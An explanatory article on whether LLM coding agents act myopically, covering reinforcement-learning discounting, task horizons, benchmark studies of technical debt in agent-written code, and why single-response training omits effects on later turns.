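# Myopia in language models' multi-step coding work, and whether reinforcement learning on full trajectories reduces it

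## How a coding agent works, and what myopia means in it

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model do software work over many steps. The model issues a command, reads the output and issues another, until it submits a result. An agent is myopic when it picks what scores best at the current step and gives too little weight to whether that choice makes later steps harder.

One suspected cause of myopia is that much of training scores a single response to a single prompt. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, can instead run over a full trajectory, meaning every step of a task from start to finish, so that a reward earned late also trains the choices made early. This might make agents more far-sighted, or it might mainly make them better at fixing their mistakes afterwards.

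### One bug fix, turn by turn

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model sends it a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message.

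Suppose a user reports that invoices in a small billing program come out a cent wrong whenever a discount applies. The loop might run like this:

1. The model searches the project for the word "discount". The output lists `invoice.py`, `refund.py` and a file of tests.
2. It opens `invoice.py` and finds the fault. The code rounds each line of the invoice to a whole cent and then adds up the lines, so the small errors pile up.
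3. It edits the file so that rounding happens once, on the total.
4. It runs the tests. The invoice tests pass, but a refund test now fails: `refund.py` carries its own copy of the old rounding, and refunds no longer match invoices.
5. It opens `refund.py`.
6. It makes the same change there.
7. It runs the tests again, and all of them pass.
8. It submits.

At step 3 the model could instead have moved the rounding into one shared function for both files to call. That takes longer and makes no test pass sooner, so whether it is the better choice depends entirely on what comes afterwards.

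Each numbered step is a turn, meaning one model response followed by whatever the environment returns. Other sources use the word differently, which can mislead. Bolin uses "turn" for the whole exchange between a user's message and the agent's closing message, which may contain hundreds of tool calls. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) studies competitive programming, where the model writes a complete program each turn. The model sees how its program did on public tests and tries again until it passes them or runs out of turns, and private tests then grade only the last program. A new program can replace the old one entirely, whereas an edit to a repository stays until a later turn undoes it.

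### Rewards, returns and policies

The steps from the first search to the submission make up one trajectory, usually written $\tau$. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, set out the notation for an agent much like the one above, with shell commands, an edit command that replaces a range of lines, some search tools and a submit command that ends the attempt. Before turn $t$, the agent has a history $h_t$ of every earlier action and observation. Its policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, assigns a probability to each possible next response $a_t$ given that history, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. Training changes $\theta$, which changes these probabilities.

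A reward, $r_t$, is a number that scores what happened at turn $t$. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches it to the marker that closes the model's response, so that the score belongs to the response as a whole. The return, $G_t$, adds the present reward to the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks each reward further with each turn of delay. Small differences in $\gamma$ matter over long tasks. A reward fifty turns away keeps about half of one percent of its value at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 60 percent at $\gamma = 0.99$.

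Some invented numbers for the choice at step 3 show the effect. Suppose the quick edit earns 2 points immediately and nothing over the next two turns, which the agent spends tracking down the refund failure. The shared function earns nothing immediately and 2 points in each of the next two turns. Over these three turns, the quick edit has a return of 2 and the shared function a return of $2\gamma + 2\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0$, the quick edit is better, at 2 against 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shared function is better, at 3.42 against 2. The preference flips at a $\gamma$ of about 0.62, even though the code and the agent's skill are the same.

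In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto call an agent "myopic" if its discount factor is $\gamma = 0$, so that its objective contains only the immediate reward. They note that such an agent could still maximise the whole return if each action affected only its own reward, because it could then maximise each reward separately. In general, though, taking the immediate reward can cut off access to larger ones later.

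Few people would train a coding agent with $\gamma$ set to 0, and it would make no sense with the usual reward. Golubev and colleagues give a base reward of 1 if the final patch passes the validation tests and 0 if it fails, minus a penalty for overlong attempts. Earlier turns receive no reward of their own, so with a discount factor of 0 only the submission turn would provide a training signal. Short-sightedness in language-model training more commonly comes from where the episode ends. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the return adds up rewards. If each response is its own episode with its own score, the return includes nothing after that response, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

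### Does the action change what comes next?

Reinforcement learning separates two kinds of problem by a single question: does this action change what the agent faces next?

A model that answers a stream of unrelated programming questions gets a score for each answer, and its answers don't affect which questions come next. This is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a context (the question), an action (the answer) and a reward (the score), in which the action doesn't influence later contexts. Treating each answer separately therefore loses nothing, which is the harmless case in Sutton and Barto's condition.

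In the billing bug, by contrast, the edit at step 3 caused the test failure at step 4. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The probability of the next state can depend on $a$, whereas in a contextual bandit it is the same for every $a$. An early action can therefore be good or bad because of its effect on later states, which its own reward does not include.

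Another difficulty is that a coding agent never sees the whole state. Golubev and colleagues define the state to include the entire file system, the source code and the running processes, but the agent observes only the output of its commands. The second copy of the rounding code was in `refund.py` from the start, but it was not in the agent's history until a test failed and the agent went to look.

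A turn can affect later turns through the files it changes and through the transcript. Every command and its output go into the prompt for the next query, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Bolin explains that Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. An agent that prints an enormous log at turn 2 therefore uses up some of the space it needs at turn 40, even if it has not changed any code.

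Whether a task counts as a bandit or a sequential problem also depends on how researchers formulate it. They must decide what counts as an action. If every token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, even a single answer is a long sequence of actions, but Golubev and colleagues call this a degenerate case because the environment gives no feedback along the way. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training agents, treats each interaction round as an action. Researchers must also decide whether to use the sequential structure at all. *COBALT* (2026) starts from a Markov decision process for multi-turn code generation, then reduces it to a contextual bandit and trains the model to optimise each program greedily. It argues that the next program can fix a bad one, but whether that is true depends on the kind of task.

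### Four horizons

A horizon is how far into the future an objective includes consequences. A coding agent has four horizons worth distinguishing, and people who call language models short-sighted do not always mean the same one.

The shortest horizon is the next token. A language model writes one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on the text so far. It can still plan further ahead within a response, although people sometimes conclude from this process that it can't.

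The next horizon is the rest of the response. When the model edits `invoice.py`, the first line of the edit has to fit with the last. Training that scores complete responses covers this horizon because it uses the score for the whole edit to train the model's choice of opening tokens.

An action can also affect later turns of the same task. The edit at step 3 can be flawless in itself and still cause the refund failure at step 4. A search at step 1 may earn no reward by itself but save five turns later. Only an objective that adds up rewards across turns counts these effects.

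The longest horizon includes later tasks on the same code. Suppose that a month after the fix, the company starts billing in yen, which has no cents. If the agent changed the rounding in two places, the next agent must find both and may miss one, whereas a shared function would need only one change. Both versions earn full reward on the original task, because both pass all its tests.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over this longest horizon. An agent writes a program to a first specification and then extends its own code as new specifications arrive, over 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in all. The benchmark never replaces the agent's code with a clean reference solution between checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a command-line tool for searching source code. The first checkpoint asks for exact and regular-expression matching in Python files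 only. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds matching by the structure of the code, the fourth adds selector rules and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes Python at the first checkpoint has to rewrite its code extensively at the second and again at the fifth, which it could have avoided by building a general interface for parsers.

Arguments about training on whole trajectories concern both later turns and later tasks. In the formal theory, later turns belong to the same episode, while later tasks fall outside it. Sutton and Barto define episodes so that each one begins independently of how the last one ended. That assumption is reasonable for games of chess but false for successive changes to one codebase, because the second change starts from whatever the first one left behind. An agent could therefore maximise its return on every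 task, with no discounting, and still be myopic about how its changes to the code affect later tasks.

### Myopia and inability

By late 2026, agents can work over many steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a "50% time horizon", the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. The 95 percent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR's test suite held few tasks that long. METR's newer evaluations were published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported from that update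 that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but still fall short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgment.

This kind of time horizon measures how long a task is, not how far ahead the agent looked while doing it. An agent can get through a day's work by patching the code, breaking something, reading the failure and patching again. Agents can evidently keep working through long tasks, so the question about myopia is how they choose what to do.

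Even a choice that turns out badly is weak evidence of myopia, because the same quick edit at step 3 can have several causes. One possible cause is that training never rewarded attention to later turns. The model might then correctly predict the refund failure if asked, but make the quick edit anyway because training never rewarded it for acting on such predictions. This is myopia in the strict sense, the kind that rewards from later turns ought to correct.

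Alternatively, the agent may be unable to foresee the failure, either because it has not opened `refund.py` or because it has read the file and cannot work out how the two pieces of code interact. Better reasoning would help here, but a longer return might not. This inability can be hard to separate from myopia, though, because opening `refund.py` before editing uses a turn and earns no immediate reward. An agent that misses the failure because it never looked at the file may have been myopic one turn earlier.

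Another possibility, which matters most for later tasks, is that nobody told the agent more work would follow. In Orlanski and colleagues' main experiments, the agent receives the current specification and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or any later specification. The prompt tells it only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies. An agent that hard-codes Python under those instructions may be making a sensible choice, and a human contractor with the same brief might well do the same. General interfaces take time to write, and that time is wasted if the tool never has to handle another language.

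Experimenters can partly distinguish these explanations. If an agent correctly predicts the breakage but makes the quick edit anyway, inability is a poor explanation. If it switches to the shared function once told about the yen invoices, it probably lacked that information when it made the earlier choice. Without either check, a low score on later work is consistent with all three explanations.

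## Measuring the later cost of agents' earlier choices

Technical debt is software engineers' term for the extra work that a change made to meet an immediate need creates later. In the billing program, the second copy of the rounding code is technical debt because it adds work when the company starts billing in yen. In *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 sources on the technical debt that language models add to software, 73 of them blogs, industry reports and similar material, and found no standard benchmark for it.

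SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark, tracks the structure of a program while an agent keeps extending it, which draws attention to tangled code. SWE-Maintain, also from 2026, measures how much worse an agent does on a task because it starts from its own earlier work. It highlights program behaviour that the agent had left broken.

### Programs that agents extend themselves

In SlopCodeBench, the benchmark with the code search tool, a specification describes only what the program must do at the command line or over a web interface, so the agent decides which files and functions to create. Orlanski and colleagues also hide the tests from the agent, because a visible test suite, like a prescribed internal interface, would reveal how the program ought to be organised.

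None of the 15 models tested got through a whole problem without failing a test. Under the strictest score, a checkpoint is solved only if the code passes all the tests for that checkpoint and every earlier one. GPT 5.5 did best, solving 14.8 percent of the 196 checkpoints. Its score was 28.1 percent when the tests of earlier checkpoints did not count. On the core tests alone, which cover behaviour that the specification spells out, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 67.3 percent. The stronger agents therefore built the main feature about two times in three, but usually failed on an edge case or on something from an earlier checkpoint.

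In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 35 of the problems and describe pass rates as near saturation. Their pass rate is the share of hidden tests that the final program passes. A program can pass nearly all its tests and still fail the strict score, so their result can't be compared directly with the 14.8 percent.

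Orlanski and colleagues also score the shape of the code, because a program can pass its tests while becoming harder to extend. Their first measure, structural erosion, is about how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each simple branch. Each function $f$ gets a mass that combines its complexity with its length in source lines (SLOC):

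$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,\text{CC}(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

A hypothetical program has one 64-line function of complexity 16 and four 16-line functions of complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × 8 = 128. The small ones have a mass of 4 × 4 = 16 each, or 64 together. Erosion is 128 / 192, about 0.67. If the agent split the large function into four functions of complexity 5 or less, erosion would drop to zero, even if the logic were no simpler.

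The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines of code}}$$

A set of 137 patterns flags wasteful lines, such as a line that sets a variable the code uses only once. The formula takes the union of flagged and duplicated lines, so a line that is both counts only once.

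In one solution to the code search problem, a single function had reached 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule and every kind of match inside one loop. The growth was more extreme in a problem called `forge`, where the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program went from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, each of seven command-line options had its own pair of nearly identical branches. As with the rounding in the billing program, the agent duplicated code instead of writing a shared helper.

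Erosion rose in 77 percent of agent trajectories and verbosity in 75.5 percent. Across all checkpoints, agent code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the current versions of 473 Python repositories written mostly by people.

Human code declines as well. Erosion rose in 103 of 196 human repositories (53 percent), and verbosity rose in 256 of 378 (68 percent), which is not far below the figure for agents. The speeds differ more, with erosion growing by 0.0264 per checkpoint in agent code and 0.0053 per step in human code. But checkpoints and human steps are hard to compare. A checkpoint adds a feature to a program that was empty a few checkpoints earlier, while a human step is the gap between two commits sampled from a repository's history, which could cover a one-line change or years of work. The fivefold difference in speed is therefore less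 well supported than the finding that agent code is more eroded.

The erosion score is a poor guide to whether later work becomes harder. Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion at one checkpoint had a correlation of −0.018 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.167 with the cost of that checkpoint. Lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) adds that the score does not reflect where in the program the complexity sits. That could matter a good deal, since a tangled function does little harm if no later task needs to touch it.

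### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three models, since the agents may have written tangled code because nobody had asked for anything else. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as giant functions, heavy nesting and long if/else chains. The "plan-first" prompt contains instructions to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then clean it up.

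| Model | Prompt | Strictly solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Baseline | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Baseline | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
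| GPT 5.5 | Baseline | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code, especially the anti-slop prompt. In most cases the code started cleaner but then got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, much as it did without them. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. Cleaner code did not lead to more solved checkpoints, and GPT 5.5 did markedly worse on the strict score with both prompts.

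These prompts ask for good style in general. Neither mentions that more features are coming, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do if it knew. From the second checkpoint on, an agent could guess that more are coming, because the anti-slop prompt then describes the task as an update to match an extended specification.

### The same task from two starting points

In SlopCodeBench, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 percent over the course of a problem. The benchmark has no control group, so the drop may be due to harder later checkpoints. To isolate the effect of the agent's own code, an experimenter must also give the agent the same later task starting from someone else's code.

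*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain to measure how an agent's earlier changes affect its success on later ones. It has 100 sequences of three real changes, drawn from the histories of 50 Python repositories. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier patches and once from code with its own earlier changes. The instruction, model, limits and hidden tests stay the same, and every task begins in a fresh session. The effect of interest is the average of $Y^A - Y^D$, where $Y^D$ is 1 if the agent succeeds from the developers' code and 0 if it fails, and $Y^A$ is the same for the agent's own code.

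The comparison covered 1,996 pairs of runs across five coding systems and two models. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95 percent interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first change in each sequence, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

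When Pan and colleagues also required all earlier tests to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. They then split the pairs by whether the agent's own code already failed some of those earlier tests before the new task began:

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
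| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and new task not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

*Success means that the new task's tests and all earlier tests pass. Differences are in percentage points.*

Almost all of the disadvantage is in the second row. Some of the 21.9 points there come from the scoring, because an agent that inherits a failing test loses the point unless it fixes a fault that it wasn't asked to fix and that no visible test reveals. The last column avoids this problem by excluding the earlier tests, and it still shows a loss of 7.6 points.

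One sequence of tasks, from a library for reading code patches, shows how an agent's earlier mistake can spread to later code. The first task was to let the library parse a patch from a string. The developer wrapped the string so that the library could read it like a file. The agent instead split it into lines, which dropped the line endings and failed the hidden tests. The second task was to accept strings in another part of the library. The agent wrapped the string and passed when it started from the developer's code, but when it started from its own code, it copied its earlier line-splitting and failed again.

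The disadvantage disappeared where the agent's code passed all its earlier tests. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt lies mainly in tests left failing, and that agent code which passes is as good a starting point as the developers' code. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is slightly too strong. On the new task alone, the interval for the last row runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points, so a modest disadvantage is still possible.

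Sorting the pairs this way also means that looking only at code that still passes leaves out some of the cases in which bad structure caused harm. Suppose clumsy code from the first change causes the agent to botch the second. At the third change, the agent's code fails an earlier test, so the pair is counted in the row for broken behaviour, even though bad structure was the original cause.

Pan and colleagues describe one case in which code that passed its tests still caused trouble later. A library for reading job schedules had to run under Python 3, which had dropped some names that the old code used. The developer defined those names once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and for the next one. By the third change, the module contained other code that relied on the missing names, and the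 agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests for reasons unrelated to the new task. This is a real-repository example of the choice between the quick edit and the shared function. Such cases were uncommon. Among the 619 pairs in the last row, 36 succeeded only when starting from the developers' code and 53 only when starting from the agent's.

### Ugly structure or broken behaviour?

If tangled code hurts later work, untangling it should help. Chapados and colleagues came close to testing this. After every turn in which the agent changed code, their software measured the complexity of the edited functions, sent the agent a list of those scoring above 6, and asked it to simplify them. A control group received the same general instructions at the same points but no measurements.

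On SlopCodeBench, giving agents the measurements as feedback removed nearly all erosion. GPT-6 Luna's final erosion score was 0.696 in the control group and close to zero with feedback. Correctness did not improve. With feedback on both complexity and test coverage, the share of hidden tests passed changed by an average of −1.7 points across models, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.1. One of the statistical models Chapados and colleagues fitted suggests a small loss in correctness.

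Much of the fall in erosion came from splitting code into smaller functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use helper functions back into the code that called them, only 8 to 18 percent of the difference remained for three of the four models. Total branching also fell by 14 to 21 percent for those three, so some of the simplification was real. But the final programs worked no better, even though the agents had built every checkpoint on less eroded code. This makes it harder to treat a high erosion score as a measure of how much earlier choices hurt later work.

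*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first called EvoClaw, also points towards broken behaviour. It rebuilt 98 development milestones from the histories of seven open-source repositories in five programming languages, and agents worked through them in order on one continuing codebase. Frontier models scored above 80 percent on isolated milestones, each starting from the repository's own code, but the best score in the continuous setting was 38.03 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6.

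The score combines two quantities. Recall is the share of newly required tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixed with the tests it broke:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}} + 1}{N_{\text{fixed}} + N_{\text{broken}} + 1}$$

The final score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An average milestone has about 17 new tests to fix and more than 6,000 old ones to keep passing. An agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 17 old ones has a precision of 18/35, or 0.51, and a score of 0.68, although it broke fewer than 0.3 percent of the old tests. The drop from 80 to 38 percent partly reflects this heavy penalty for breaking old tests.

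Across the milestones, cumulative recall kept rising almost in a straight line, so the agents could still build new features. Cumulative precision levelled off because broken tests piled up faster than the agents repaired them. This agrees with SWE-Maintain, though the comparison is less controlled because an agent in the continuous setting carries both its old code and a long, partly compressed transcript between milestones, and either could hurt its work.

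So far, most of the measured later harm has come from broken behaviour. But poor structure had little chance to cause harm in any of these experiments. In SWE-Maintain, the developers had settled the architecture before the agent started work, the median patch changed 17 lines, and each sequence had only two later tasks. An agent therefore had little opportunity to make a mistake like hard-coding Python into a search tool that must later handle six languages. SlopCodeBench lets the agent choose the architecture, but its programs are small and development ends after three to eight checkpoints. Chapados and colleagues expect the benefits of simple code to appear at larger scales, which is plausible but untested.

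A better test would combine the two designs. The agent would choose an architecture and extend it many times. At each checkpoint, a second run would start from well-organised code that passes exactly the same tests, so any difference between the runs would come from the code's structure alone.

Two other projects offer only limited evidence on this question. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 very large tasks, such as rewriting Kubernetes in Rust, which they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. No combination of agent and model solved more than 30 percent of them on a single attempt. Of 526 failures analysed with the help of a language model, 99.6 percent showed signs of weak checking, meaning that better tests by the agent could plausibly have exposed the fault before it submitted. Again, the agents had left something broken without noticing. But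 each task ends with one submission that no later work builds on, so SWE-Marathon concerns length within a task. It also doesn't separate bad early decisions from late slips.

In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to compare the technical debt left by agents and by people over many software releases. They have published the design and hypotheses but no results yet. An agent will redo old fixes one at a time, always starting from the code that people had written by then. The researchers will then add up the differences to simulate how a project would have developed under agents. Because the agent never builds on its own changes, this method can estimate the debt in each fix but can't show whether one bad choice leads to another.

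### From later cost to myopia

Broken behaviour is also a doubtful sign of myopia, because most of the failures that SWE-Maintain's agents inherited came from work that had not scored well in the first place. Averaged over the ten combinations, agents working from their own history solved only about 43 percent of the first changes, and every failure they inherited at the second change came from a first change they had not solved. In 28 percent of the starting points with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid patch for the previous task. An agent that fails one task and then has trouble with the next because of that failure has not sacrificed later work for a higher immediate score. The schedule library is a better example of myopia, because the narrow fix earned full marks at the time.

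The evidence that training on single responses causes short-sighted coding is weaker still. To show this, researchers would need copies of one model that differ only in how they were trained, and none of these studies has them. The closest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who found that GPT 5.2 scored 23.30 percent in the continuous setting, while GPT 5.2-Codex, the version specialised for coding, scored 13.46 percent. They suggest that tuning for isolated coding tasks may not carry over to long-running maintenance. The scores fit the theory, but the two models may differ in many ways that outsiders can't see.

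*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, describes two features of training that could make code wordy. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to favour longer responses, and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has a bias that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. According to the review, no one had directly studied how either affects code quality. Either could make code bloated even if the model were not myopic.

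A simpler explanation for some of the pattern is that the agents followed the prompt. SlopCodeBench doesn't tell them about later features or give them a record of earlier conversations, and its baseline prompt includes the sentence "That is all you need to do."

Results for Claude Haiku 5.5 give some support to this explanation. Its erosion on SlopCodeBench was about 0.43 with no extra messages and 0.046 with the control group's general instructions, which contained no measurements. A reminder was evidently enough to make the model write code without overgrown functions, so inability is a poor explanation for its usual style. These results don't show whether the model had learned to neglect structure because no reward depended on it, or was reasonably doing only what the prompt asked.

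## Why training on prompt-response pairs ignores later turns

Before a language model works as a coding agent, it is trained to predict existing text, then to imitate good responses, and then to write responses that people or automatic tests score highly. Each stage of training can leave out the effect of a response on later turns, though not always in the same way.

### Pretraining prepares for later tokens

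Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in existing text. This training is less short-sighted than it looks, even though the loss, a number that measures error, is computed separately at each position. Language models are usually transformers, in which the computation at one position produces hidden states (lists of numbers) that later positions can read. If the model predicts badly at position 50, training also adjusts the computation at position 10 that position 50 drew on.

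Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wrote this out. Let $\ell_j$ be the expected loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights as used at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, so the full training signal is a double sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, and the terms with $j > i$ push the computation there to help with later predictions.

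A model might therefore compute something that doesn't help its current prediction because it will help later ones, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. But hidden states could also help later positions by accident, if the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to serve later ones. They call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. To tell the two apart, they trained models with the $j > i$ terms removed. Such a "myopic" model can still read its earlier hidden states, but nothing in training shapes those states for later use. The increase in loss over a normal model measures how much pre-caching matters.

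They first built an artificial task that practically requires pre-caching. The model reads a stream of random numbers and must sometimes output the sum of a sine function applied to each of the last ten. The task is easy if the model computes and stores each sine as the number arrives, and very hard if it has to compute all ten at once. Normally trained models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than always answering zero.

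The difference was small on ordinary text. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation for small models. But the difference grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

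In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, however, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) repeated the comparison with tiny models trained on children's stories and found a much larger difference, 3.29 against 2.53, so size isn't the only thing that matters. In Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, they found that features that mattered unusually much for later tokens, relative to the next one, tended to concern code and other formal text, but so did features that mattered unusually little. When they amplified the first kind, the model wrote more code than usual. Pre-caching may therefore matter more for programming than for prose.

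*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word and to prepare the text before it. For example, a model that plans continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" instead of "a" because it already represents "accountant" internally. In the Qwen-3 family, only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this reliably. When the models completed rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by altering its internal representation, but the words leading up to it did not fit the new rhyme any better. They contrast this with earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did build a line of verse towards a rhyme chosen in advance.

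Other studies of small models also find that they plan only a short distance ahead. *ParaScopes* (2025) estimates that Llama 3.2 3B looks ahead roughly 5 to 10 tokens at paragraph breaks, and *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that planning weakens drastically with distance. But the range depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found a short range on grammar tasks and a longer one on path-finding. These results don't set a limit for the much larger models that now run coding agents, which can also write out a plan in words.

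### The model's output changes nothing during imitation

Pretraining gives even a model that pre-caches heavily no incentive to choose a token for its effect on later text. The blog post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this "consequence-blindness". The training text already exists, so the model's prediction doesn't change which token comes next. Suppose the text contains a program in which somebody copied the rounding code into a second file. The model gets the lowest loss by predicting the copying, even if the rest of the file shows the problems this caused. Its hidden states may help it predict those problems, but pretraining doesn't teach it to avoid them.

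The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, keeps this structure. Training takes a history $h$ and a good response $a^*$, written by a person or a stronger model, and lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h)$. If the demonstrator wrote a shared rounding function with refunds in mind, the model learns to write shared functions too. Imitation can pass on far-sighted habits even though training never scores the model on the consequences of its responses. Developers can also keep only the demonstrations that ended in a working program, so that later turns influence which early responses the model copies.

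The loss measures how unlikely the demonstrated response was under the model, not what the model's own alternative would have caused. A harmless difference in wording can therefore raise the loss as much as an edit that breaks refunds. The model also never has to continue from its own mistake, because the next training example continues from the demonstrator's response, a practice called teacher forcing. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan and that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may increase it, but they did not test this.

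Preference training does let the model try its own responses. In the usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares two responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns a score $r$ that predicts the rater's choices:

$$P(a \succ a' \mid h) = \sigma\big(r(h,a) - r(h,a')\big)$$

Here $a \succ a'$ means that the rater prefers $a$, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The language model then learns to write responses with high scores. Single-turn reinforcement learning on code works the same way, except that the score often comes from running tests. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning on language models first succeeded in this single-response setting, and how researchers later extended it to whole conversations.

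### The missing term

The single-response objective is the expected score of a response to a history drawn from a fixed collection $D$:

$$J_{\text{single}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\, r(h,a) \,\big]$$

The trajectory objective is the expected return when the model acts at every turn:

$$J_{\text{traj}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \big]$$

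The difference is easiest to see in what each objective counts for one response. The single-response objective counts $r(h,a)$. The trajectory objective counts what reinforcement learning calls the action value:

$$Q^\pi(h,a) = r(h,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{h' \sim p(\cdot \mid h,a)}\big[\, V^\pi(h') \,\big]$$

$V^\pi(h')$ is the agent's expected return from the next history $h'$ onwards if it keeps following its current policy. Single-response training lacks this second term, which includes all the effects of the response on later turns, such as breaking the refund code, revealing a useful file or filling the transcript with a log.

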